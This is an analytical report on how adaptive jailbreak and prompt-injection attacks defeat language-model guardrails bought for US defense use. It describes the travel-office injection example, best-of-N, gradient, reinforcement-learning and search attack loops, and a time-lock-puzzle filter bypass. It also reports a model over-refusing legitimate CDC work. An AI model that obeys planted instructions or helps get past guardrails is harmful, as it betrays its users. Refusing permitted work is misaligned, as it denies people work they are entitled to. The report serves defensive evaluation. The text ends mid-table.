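# Adaptive attacks on the guardrails of language models bought for defense use

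## Guarded language models and their use in defense

Developers add guardrails to large language models to stop them from producing text or taking actions that the developer or operator forbids. In published tests of many guardrails, almost no attack gets through. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve guardrails, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. The adapted attacks got past all twelve, and for most of them succeeded in over 90% of test cases.

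The finding matters to armed forces because they now buy commercial models for everyday work. Nasr and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI and Google supply models to the US Department of Defense (DOD), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. Anthropic did too, until a dispute in early 2026 over how DOD could use its model. A buyer who accepts a system partly because of a low rate of successful attacks needs to know what kind of test produced that rate and which of the several things called "guardrails" it tested.

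### The basic terms

An imaginary military travel office gives its staff a chat assistant built on a commercial model. To compare prices, the assistant can look up the discounts that hotels have agreed with the office. The office does not want travelers to learn these discounts.

A **guardrail** is any measure added to or around a language model to stop outputs or actions that its developer or operator forbids. Here it might be a standing instruction telling the assistant to keep discounts confidential, or a program that scans each reply before the traveler sees it. Researchers usually call such a measure a "defense", which can be confusing in a military context.

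A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails forbid. For example, a traveler has jailbroken the assistant if they ask for a short play in which a clerk reads the discount list aloud, and the play contains the real list.

In a **prompt injection**, a third party plants instructions in text the model reads, such as a document or email, to turn the model against its user's intent. For example, a hotel could add a line to its booking confirmations asking any assistant that reads them to recommend that hotel first, and the traveler may never see it. Nasr and colleagues observe that jailbreaks are usually used to get content that is dangerous to the public, while injections tend to harm particular users, for instance by leaking their data, changing their files or sending email they never authorized.

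An **agent** is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email, search files or run code. If the travel office lets its assistant make bookings by itself, the hotel's planted line can cost the office money instead of only slanting a recommendation.

The **attack success rate** is the share of either attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its goal, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a tester tries to extract ten confidential discounts from a model, making ten attempts at each. If one attempt at each discount works, the rate is 10% of attempts but 100% of test cases. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the second figure.

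A **static test** uses a fixed set of attacks written before the guardrail was known. The travel office might download two hundred trick requests that worked on older assistants, run each once and count the failures. An attacker designs or optimizes an **adaptive attack** against the particular guardrail under test. For example, a tester might notice that the reply scanner checks only for digits, and then ask for the discounts spelled out in words.

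A **threat model** describes an attacker's knowledge, access, resources and goal. The hotel knows that the office uses an assistant. It can send the office email but never sees what the assistant does with it. It can spare one employee for an afternoon, and it wants more bookings. A change in any of these may change whether the same guardrail holds.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and internal states, and can calculate how a change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. At one level these include the scores the model gives to the possible next pieces of text, and at the most restricted level they are the finished text alone. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they are more interested in whether a guardrail works than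 in how much computing it takes to break. They add that a guardrail that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours does not have the kind of security that encryption has. Assuming this much computing power might be harsh for a shop's customer-service bot, but it seems about right for a military system, because a foreign intelligence service can certainly afford the cluster. The attacker's level of access is harder to judge, because an outsider cannot query a closed military network at will but may be able to practice on a public version of the same model.

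### Four families of guardrail

Nasr and colleagues sort the guardrails they attacked into four families, according to where the protection sits.

*Instructions in the prompt.* The operator adds text to the model's input that tells it how to behave. Early versions were a few words long, and attackers soon learned to write counter-instructions. Among the later, more carefully designed versions, Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell the user's task from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, so that the model reads the request last. A third method, RPO, searches automatically for protective wording that stops a collection of earlier attacks. All of these are inexpensive, and an operator can add them without changing the model.

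*Training against known attacks.* The developer generates examples of attacks and trains the model to resist them, hoping that it will also resist attacks not among the examples. Circuit Breakers applies this idea to jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign apply it to prompt injection. A buyer who rents access to a closed model generally cannot do this training and has to rely on the vendor.

A separate filter model, usually much smaller than the main model, checks the main model's input or output and labels it safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the user gets a stock refusal. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters of this kind, each a small language model trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google sells a proprietary filter called Model Armor. Filters are popular because they don't change the main model and because one filter can in principle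 cover many kinds of attack. However, they raise false alarms. A planted instruction may look like ordinary office business, and a filter strict enough to catch it will also block real office business.

*Hidden checks* are tests that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the detector fails to repeat the key, something in the text has probably hijacked it, and the system flags the text. MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the tool outputs from the first run. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call cannot have come from the user's request, so it presumably came from instructions hidden in the data. Both methods are ingenious, but they rely on secrecy, which security engineers have long distrusted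 because they usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works.

Products on sale commonly combine several of these, and the combination can vary by customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits against DOD, describes Anthropic's model Claude in its undisputed facts. The commercial version has three layers of protection: training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a limited monitor in place of the real-time safeguards. The monitor records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything or alter what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. So an attack success rate measured on the commercial version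 with its real-time safeguards on would not describe the version the military received.

### What DOD has bought

DOD's largest deployment is GenAI.mil, a platform where its personnel can use approved versions of commercial models. As Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, DOD unveiled the platform in December 2025 and intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the first product on it, and officials said then that Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow. On August 31, 2026, DOD added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which Starshield AI supplies, but it never added Claude.

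ChatGPT Mil was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). DOD expects people to use it for document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Its core features are chat, files, projects and custom assistants that users set up for repeated jobs. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms, a task like those in the imagined travel office above. Staff in logistics and administration handle invoices, bids and letters from outside the department all day, and a model may read any of these through the file feature.

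Use of GenAI.mil has grown fast, though the published counts measure slightly different things. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gave 80,000 users at the December launch and 1.5 million daily users by mid-June. About two weeks later, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the number at almost 1.7 million, which makes it a little doubtful that 1.5 million people were logging in every day. In late September, a senior DOD official gave the latest figure, more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Even on a cautious reading, well over half of the people DOD built the platform for have used it.

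All three products hold an authorization at Impact Level 5. DOD uses Impact Levels to grade the cloud environments that host its data. Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive information that is unclassified but not public, and classified material requires a higher one. The grade applies to the hosting environment, so a service could meet every requirement for storing data safely and still run a model that follows instructions planted in an invoice. The rules on testing and authorization therefore need separate treatment.

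Claude was in some ways more established in DOD than the competing models on GenAI.mil. US defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received authorization for Impact Level 4 and 5 work, and the following month DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A dispute over guardrails kept Claude off GenAI.mil, though "guardrails" in that dispute had little to do with jailbreaks.

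### Three meanings of "guardrail"

In public discussion of military AI, "guardrail" refers to at least three things: the vendor's usage limits, the model's safety refusals, and the protection of military users against hostile outsiders.

*Usage limits* are contract terms in which the customer agrees not to use the model for purposes the vendor lists. A customer who wants to ignore them does not need a jailbreak. Anthropic's policy for DOD work allowed many uses that its commercial policy did not, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found it undisputed that this policy was purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how DOD used the model. Such a limit is not strictly a guardrail as defined earlier,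 because it does not itself stop any output.

*Safety refusals* are technical restraints on the user, in which the model, or a filter attached to it, declines a request that the developer classes as harmful. Jailbreaks are attacks on these restraints. Refusals can also be a nuisance for government customers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous pathogens look much the same whether they come from a public health laboratory or from someone who intends harm. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem.

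*Protection against a third party* is also technical, but the user is the one it protects. It covers whatever keeps an outsider from using a planted document or email to make the model leak files, falsify a summary or send a message. Prompt injections are attacks on this protection. A legitimate military user is unlikely to want less of it.

Refusals and third-party protection overlap somewhat. DOD, as the operator, also forbids its own users some things, such as passing sensitive material to people who do not need it, and a dishonest or careless insider might try to jailbreak the model to get around those rules. The objection to refusals is mainly that the vendor chooses them.

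### The dispute between DOD and Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 DOD and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. DOD asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the first limit partly by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every DOD contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. At a meeting on February 24 Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

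Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause, and Amodei publicly refused on February 26. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a firm from defense contracts because of dangers such as sabotage or spying, and also barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. DOD used two statutes for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have so far disagreed.

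On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Lin held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, and acted arbitrarily and outside the procurement statute it relied on. Two factual points in the ruling matter for guardrails. The government had first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door after delivery, but by the time of the ruling neither side disputed that the company had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Lin said explicitly that DOD remained free to buy from any vendor it chose.

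The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, upholding by two votes to one the parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The August ruling stayed in effect because it concerned the other statute.

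On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably take it up, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favoring the executive.

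The courts applied different laws, but they also seem to have had different guardrails in mind. On the facts before Judge Lin, the usage limits were contract terms, which, unlike a refusal, cannot make a model stop in the middle of an operation. ABC News reported that the appeals majority relied both on Claude's "built-in restrictions" and on the unresolved contract dispute, which conflates the two. The evidence in the August ruling suggests that Claude Gov seldom refused military users. The refusals that the government's briefs repeatedly cited were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on the commercial model, and it was undisputed that, apart from the quarrel over usage limits, Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

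Little of this history concerns attackers, which is useful for a buyer of guarded models to know. DOD wanted the vendor's usage limits removed and had an understandable interest in fewer refusals. Neither is a reason to accept weaker protection against prompt injection, and a department that worries about sabotage of its AI systems ought to want stronger protection. An "all lawful uses" clause settles what DOD may do with a model, but it doesn't address how a foreign intelligence service could manipulate that model by planting instructions in a document it reads.

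Developers often build refusals and resistance to injection in the same ways, by training the model further or adding filters, so a vendor that loosens refusals for a military customer could accidentally weaken resistance to injection. Nothing in the court record suggests that this happened with Claude Gov. But the possibility is a reason for a buyer to ask for separate attack success rates, one for users trying to get forbidden content and one for outsiders trying to hijack the model, both measured on the version the buyer will receive.

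## Why a near-zero attack rate on a fixed test can mislead

Even if a buyer gets separate rates for jailbreaks and injections, both measured on the right version of the model, they still need to ask where the attacks came from. A static test estimates how often a guardrail fails on average, but an opponent can search for the attack that works best.

### An average and a maximum

Let $s(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ gets past a given guardrail. It is a probability, rather than a plain yes or no, because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can fail once and work the next time. A static test estimates the average

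$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of attacks in the test and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the attacks themselves. Security depends on a different quantity,

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

where $A$ is the set of all attacks that the opponent could find and send under the threat model, and "max" picks out the highest success probability in that set.

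$R_{\text{test}}$ cannot exceed $R_{\text{worst}}$ as long as the opponent could also send the attacks in the test, but it can be far lower. Suppose one of the imagined travel office's two hundred old tricks always works and the other 199 never do. The average success rate is 0.5% and the worst case is 100%. If the list leaves out the trick that works, the average is zero and the worst case is still 100%.

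A fixed test will often omit the strongest attack, because developers read the same public lists of old attacks as testers do and can prepare for them. Nasr and colleagues remark that defeating one fixed attack strategy is usually straightforward. The set of attacks available to the opponent, $A$, also grows whenever the opponent gets more computing power or better access, so the worst-case attack success rate, $R_{\text{worst}}$, can rise while the guardrail and its test score stay the same.

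Nobody can calculate this maximum for a language model, because there are too many possible inputs. A tester can only raise the lower bound. Finding an attack that works 60% of the time proves that $R_{\text{worst}}$ is at least 60%. A static test in which every attack fails leaves the bound at about zero, where it was before the test.

### Two worked examples

Even the average attack success rate is less certain than a perfect score suggests. Suppose a guardrail stops all 300 attacks in a test, and that the trials are independent, each with the same chance $p$ of success. The chance that none succeeds is $(1-p)^{300}$. At $p = 1\%$ this is about 4.9%, so a guardrail with a true failure rate of 1% would get a perfect score roughly one time in twenty. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is therefore about 1%. In general, after $n$ trials without a success, this limit is about $3/n$ (the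 "rule of three"), so supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a success. The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, and 300 rewordings of ten tricks may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

The other calculation concerns an attacker who can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

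$$1-(1-p)^k$$

because $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ fail. With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 500$ the result is 99.3%, and the attacker has an even chance by the 69th attempt. So a guardrail that scored 300 out of 300 could still fall, almost certainly, to someone with 500 tries. In a prompt injection the tries needn't even come one after another. A hostile supplier who sends slightly different invoices to 500 offices gets 500 attempts from one mailing.

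### When attempts are not independent

The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ can overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger when attempts at some goals never succeed. Suppose an attacker has 100 forbidden goals, and every attempt at one of them succeeds while every attempt at the other 99 fails. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, as before, but after 500 attempts at each goal the attacker has still achieved only 1% of them.

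Something similar happens with real guardrails. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker 100 attempts at each of 100 forbidden behaviors. On one open model, a guardrail that stopped 99.8% of single attempts failed at least once on 12 of the behaviors, while a separate filter that stopped only 95.6% failed on 10. The first guardrail looks about twenty times better per attempt, but the two are about equally good against a patient attacker. With one shared $p$ for all behaviors, the formula would have predicted failures on about 18 behaviors for the first guardrail and 99 for the filter. The filter failed on far fewer than predicted because its roughly 440 failures were concentrated on just ten behaviors, whereas the first guardrail's 20 or so were spread over twelve.

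The formula understates the danger when the attacker learns, because $p$ then rises from one attempt to the next. The automated attacks of Nasr and colleagues score each attempt and use the score to choose the next one. A skilled attacker can also start with a higher $p$. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that combining random variation with another known method cut the attempts needed to succeed on 74% of forbidden requests on one model from about 6,000 to 274.

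A test can also contain fewer attempts than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues found that a hundred attempts in their own early runs were the same attempt repeated, because neither the prompt nor the model's random choices varied. They now recommend counting the distinct responses.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Hughes and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling, in which the attacker sends up to $N$ randomly altered versions of the same request and stops at the first harmful answer. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and checked by hand every answer that an automated judge flagged. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model long since replaced, a single unaltered request worked in 0.6% of cases. With 100 altered versions the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. All eight text systems gave harmful answers to at least half of the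 requests within 10,000 attempts. GPT-4o did so for half of the requests within 100 attempts each, at a total cost of $9. Current models may do better or worse, but these results show that a model with a near-zero attack rate on single attempts can still fail on most requests when the attacker keeps trying.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a prompt that had already worked again, it produced another harmful answer only about 20% of the time. A tester who builds a fixed test from successful prompts and runs each one once could therefore see about four in five of them fail on the same unimproved model.

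The growth is steep, but slower than the simple formula implies. A shared $p$ high enough to give 41% after 100 attempts would give practically 100% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found instead that their results roughly fit a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where ASR is the share of requests on which at least one of $N$ attempts works, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Using the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the final rate, at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. They tended to predict too low where the final rate was high.

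Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the slower growth. For each request, $1-(1-p)^k$ closely matches the success rate after $k$ attempts, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. But $p$ differs enormously between requests, and a small group with tiny values of $p$ still fails after thousands of attempts, which lowers the average. They proved that a power law appears only when enough requests have a $p$ close to zero. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had no such group, so every request eventually worked on it and the attack success rate rose faster than any power law.

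Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this explanation to forecast success rates. They let $p$ vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points, and the predictions were nearly always too low. This is because the simple formula treats a request that resists 100 attempts as unbreakable, though by the rule of three its $p$ could be as high as 3%. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had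 overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt per case may not identify the more dangerous attack.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a fixed power law, because the exponent in Biroli's data keeps rising as attempts accumulate. Other researchers had reported that success eventually speeds up to an exponential rate. Biroli attributes this to small test sets, where the curve follows a single request once only the hardest one is left. A model with five fitted constants predicted results at 10,000 attempts from results at 100 better than the Beta method did. However, Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the input, which an outsider with black-box access cannot do. Under the stricter ways of judging success, attacks never succeeded on up to 43 of the 400 requests,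 and it isn't clear whether more attempts would have changed that.

Developers face a related problem of scale even without a determined attacker, because a model in service answers vastly more queries than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wrote the chance of at least one bad output in $n$ different queries as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

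where $p_i$ is the chance that query $i$ produces the bad output, and the product multiplies the chances that each query does not. They estimated $p_i$ for every test query, including those that had produced nothing bad, and fitted a trend to the ten highest values to forecast how high the worst would be in a larger set. Going from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse landed within a factor of ten of the truth. That is useful for planning, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. More importantly, they assumed that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. The method forecasts what luck and volume will do to a guardrail, and an intelligence service would bring more than those.

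### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers had faced the same problem earlier with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In the standard attack, someone changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier mislabels it. Many papers proposed defenses and reported that they worked well.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defenses from a single leading conference that supposedly withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, which hides the slope that an attacker's search program follows toward a mistake but leaves the mistake in place. Athalye and colleagues got around this, for example by substituting a smooth approximation for the component that hid the slope. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the threat model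 in each defense's own paper. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four defenses and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The two defenses that did not mask gradients had trained the classifier on attacks, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

The defenses' inventors had mostly tested against optimizing attacks, which is more than a static test does. The attacks' searches got stuck, and the inventors mistook this for security. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs, several of which would also make sense for language models. A result is suspicious if a white-box attacker does worse than a black-box one, or if an attacker gains nothing from more freedom to change the input. They also point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single working attack is enough to refute a defense.

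### Why text is harder to test than images

The gradient tools that work on images work less well on text. A program can change a pixel's brightness slightly and keep going in whichever direction helps the attack, but it can't change a word gradually, and replacing one word can change a model's behavior unpredictably. One standard gradient method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that automated attacks outperformed people on image classifiers, while people still found worse failures than programs did on language models. So if an automated attack on a language model finds nothing, the reason may well be that the attack was weak.

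Carlini is an author of all three of these critical papers, so they are not independent opinions. But the image results are easy to check because Athalye and colleagues published their code.

Success is also harder to define for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers. An image label is either right or wrong, and researchers could limit how much an attacker changed each pixel. An attacker can give a language model almost any input, and whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of opinion. Researchers usually leave that decision to an automated judge, and Rando and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack may also fool both the guardrail and the judge, in which case the test records the attack as a failure. If a guardrail uses the same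 model as the judge and blocks everything that model flags as harmful, it will get a perfect score even if it lets harmful answers through.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack rate. In Biroli's experiments, one judge flagged 4.4% of a set of answers as unsafe and another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. A human audit found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a 100% success rate from repeating unaltered requests when the judge looked only for phrases of refusal. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review. Such errors inflate attack rates, so high rates call for some caution as well as low ones.

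Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers are more hopeful. Some think jailbreaks may in principle be an easier problem than attacks on image classifiers, since a guardrail only has to prevent certain behavior in every context, while an image classifier has to be right about every picture. Others think layers of imperfect defenses may be secure enough in practice.

### What theory rules out

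Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no general method, including better testing, can guarantee a filter that catches every harmful prompt if the filter must run much faster than the model it protects. They show that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

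The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to open. The attacker hides the harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and puts the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues assume that such puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. They also assume that the filter cannot inspect the model's internals and must let innocent prompts through. The last condition is needed because a filter could otherwise catch every harmful prompt by blocking everything.

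A similar theorem covers filters that check a model's answers, and it holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model. In that theorem, though, the harm lies in consequences neither the model nor the filter can look up, as when a business plan quietly shuts out certain customers. Two further theorems cover more powerful prompt filters, but only where the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key, in effect a planted back door.

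None of this gives a failure rate for any filter on sale. Ball and colleagues concede that the vulnerable model they built for the proof behaves in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that had once looked artificial. The warning is fair, but it is not evidence about a particular product. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) comes closer, by exploiting the gap in computing power between filter and model to attack prompt filters in actual use. The main theorem also does not cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still need the untrusted model, and who would vouch for the filter, but a military buyer might still think a second full-sized model worth the price.

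In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) describe a limit on filters that more computing would not remove. They consider a model that could produce any text, and a filter that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Such a filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some procedure always gives the correct verdict in finite time. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do damage when run is not, because no general procedure can work out in advance what every program will do. For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

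Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem, though it implies infinitely many errors, sets no minimum on the average error, so a filter might still be right almost always in ordinary use. Real outputs also have a maximum length, and for a finite set of texts a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as an impossibly long list. They advise replacing "the system must never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated adversary. Exact enforcement is possible where software can observe each action of a running program and stop it before it happens, so they prefer controlling an agent's actions to judging the text in which it requests them.

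## Controlled re-tests with automated attacks

To measure how often a guardrail fails, testers have to tailor attacks to its design and count how many succeed. Since 2024, several research groups have done this with automated attacks, mostly on guardrails whose developers had already reported good results.

### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each one came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces new ones. For example, a hotel with its own copy of the imagined travel office's assistant could write ten versions of its planted line, note which ones get the hotel even a brief mention in the reply, keep the best two, and write ten more like them.

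The loop depends heavily on the score. If the only possible scores are success and failure, and nothing has succeeded yet, all candidates look equally bad and the attacker is guessing at random. This happened in *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections. *RAISED* ran a published attack optimizer, but for most combinations of model and guardrail the score stayed at zero, so the optimizer had nothing to improve on. The paper left the runs out of its results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

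The automated versions of the loop differ mainly in how they produce new candidates and in the access they need.

A gradient attack needs white-box access. For each token of the attacker's text, the program calculates which replacements would make the desired output more likely, tries the best ones and keeps any that help. The standard version is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the 500-step method mentioned earlier.

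A reinforcement-learning attack trains one language model to attack another. Nasr and colleagues used an attacker model with no safety training. It writes a candidate attack, receives the target's reply and a score, analyzes both and tries again, five times in a session. They ran 32 sessions for each test case, and a training algorithm adjusted the attacker's parameters to favor the tactics that scored best. The score depended largely on the probability the target model assigned to the words the attack was meant to produce. A customer who receives only finished text can't calculate that probability, although in principle this kind of attack can work from finished text alone.

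A search attack keeps a pool of past attempts and asks an ordinary language model to write better ones, with no further training. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read a sample of earlier attempts and their results, then wrote eight new candidates at a time. A separate critic model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, so that a near miss counted for more than a complete failure. The program also kept candidates of different lengths and styles to avoid settling on one idea too early. It stopped after 800 queries per test case. This attack needs only the target's visible behavior, including its tool calls. Against filters, however, the attacker also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see.

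### Two earlier re-tests

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed that simple methods can jailbreak leading models. Where a model revealed the probabilities of its next tokens, they changed the attacker's text at random and kept any change that made a compliant answer more likely. For other models, they exploited weaknesses in the developer's interface. They got at least one harmful answer to each of 50 requests from every leading model they tried, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and R2D2, which its developers had trained specifically to resist attacks. Some of these models had held up well against existing attacks, so the attacks succeeded because they were adapted to each model.

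In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) re-tested eight guardrails against prompt injection, using agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. In half of the 100 test cases, the attack aimed to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorized payment, and in the other half it aimed to steal data. With white-box access, they got past each of the eight guardrails in more than 50% of test cases. On the Llama agent with no guardrail, ordinary planted instructions had worked in only 9% of cases.

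Zhan and colleagues adapted the attack to each guardrail. GCG tends to produce gibberish, which a filter that blocks improbable text easily stops, so against that filter they switched to a method that produces readable sentences. Another guardrail rewords all outside text before it reaches the agent, which usually ruins an optimized string. They built a two-stage attack so that the rewording itself would produce the string they wanted. Against Protect AI's detector, they optimized the text to work on the agent and evade the detector at the same time. The detector had caught 61% of the original attacks, but it caught only 1% of the new ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

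Both models were small even for 2025, and few real attackers of a commercial service have white-box access. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how much the guardrails interfered with ordinary work. But their measure of success, whether the agent made the attacker's tool call, was unusually clear.

### The twelve guardrails

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and published it in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. They tested each guardrail on a benchmark like the one its developers had used, using the attack they thought most likely to work. For most injection guardrails, they used AgentDojo, in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools and some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. They ran 80 of its scenarios, set in a chat service, a travel service and an office workspace. For jailbreaks, they used HarmBench.

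All percentages in the table are shares of test cases, and an attack on a test case succeeds if any candidate works. The earlier rate is either the developers' own figure or the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack when Nasr and colleagues ran it. A dash means they show the earlier rate only in a chart. The figures for the four filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model.

| Guardrail | Family | Benchmark | Earlier rate | Adaptive rate | Automated attack |
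|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Instructions in the prompt | AgentDojo | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions in the prompt | AgentDojo | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Search |
| RPO | Instructions in the prompt | HarmBench | – | 98% and 96% | Reinforcement learning and gradient |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | HarmBench | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
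| StruQ | Training | Instruction-following tasks | – | Every case tested | Reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% | Search |
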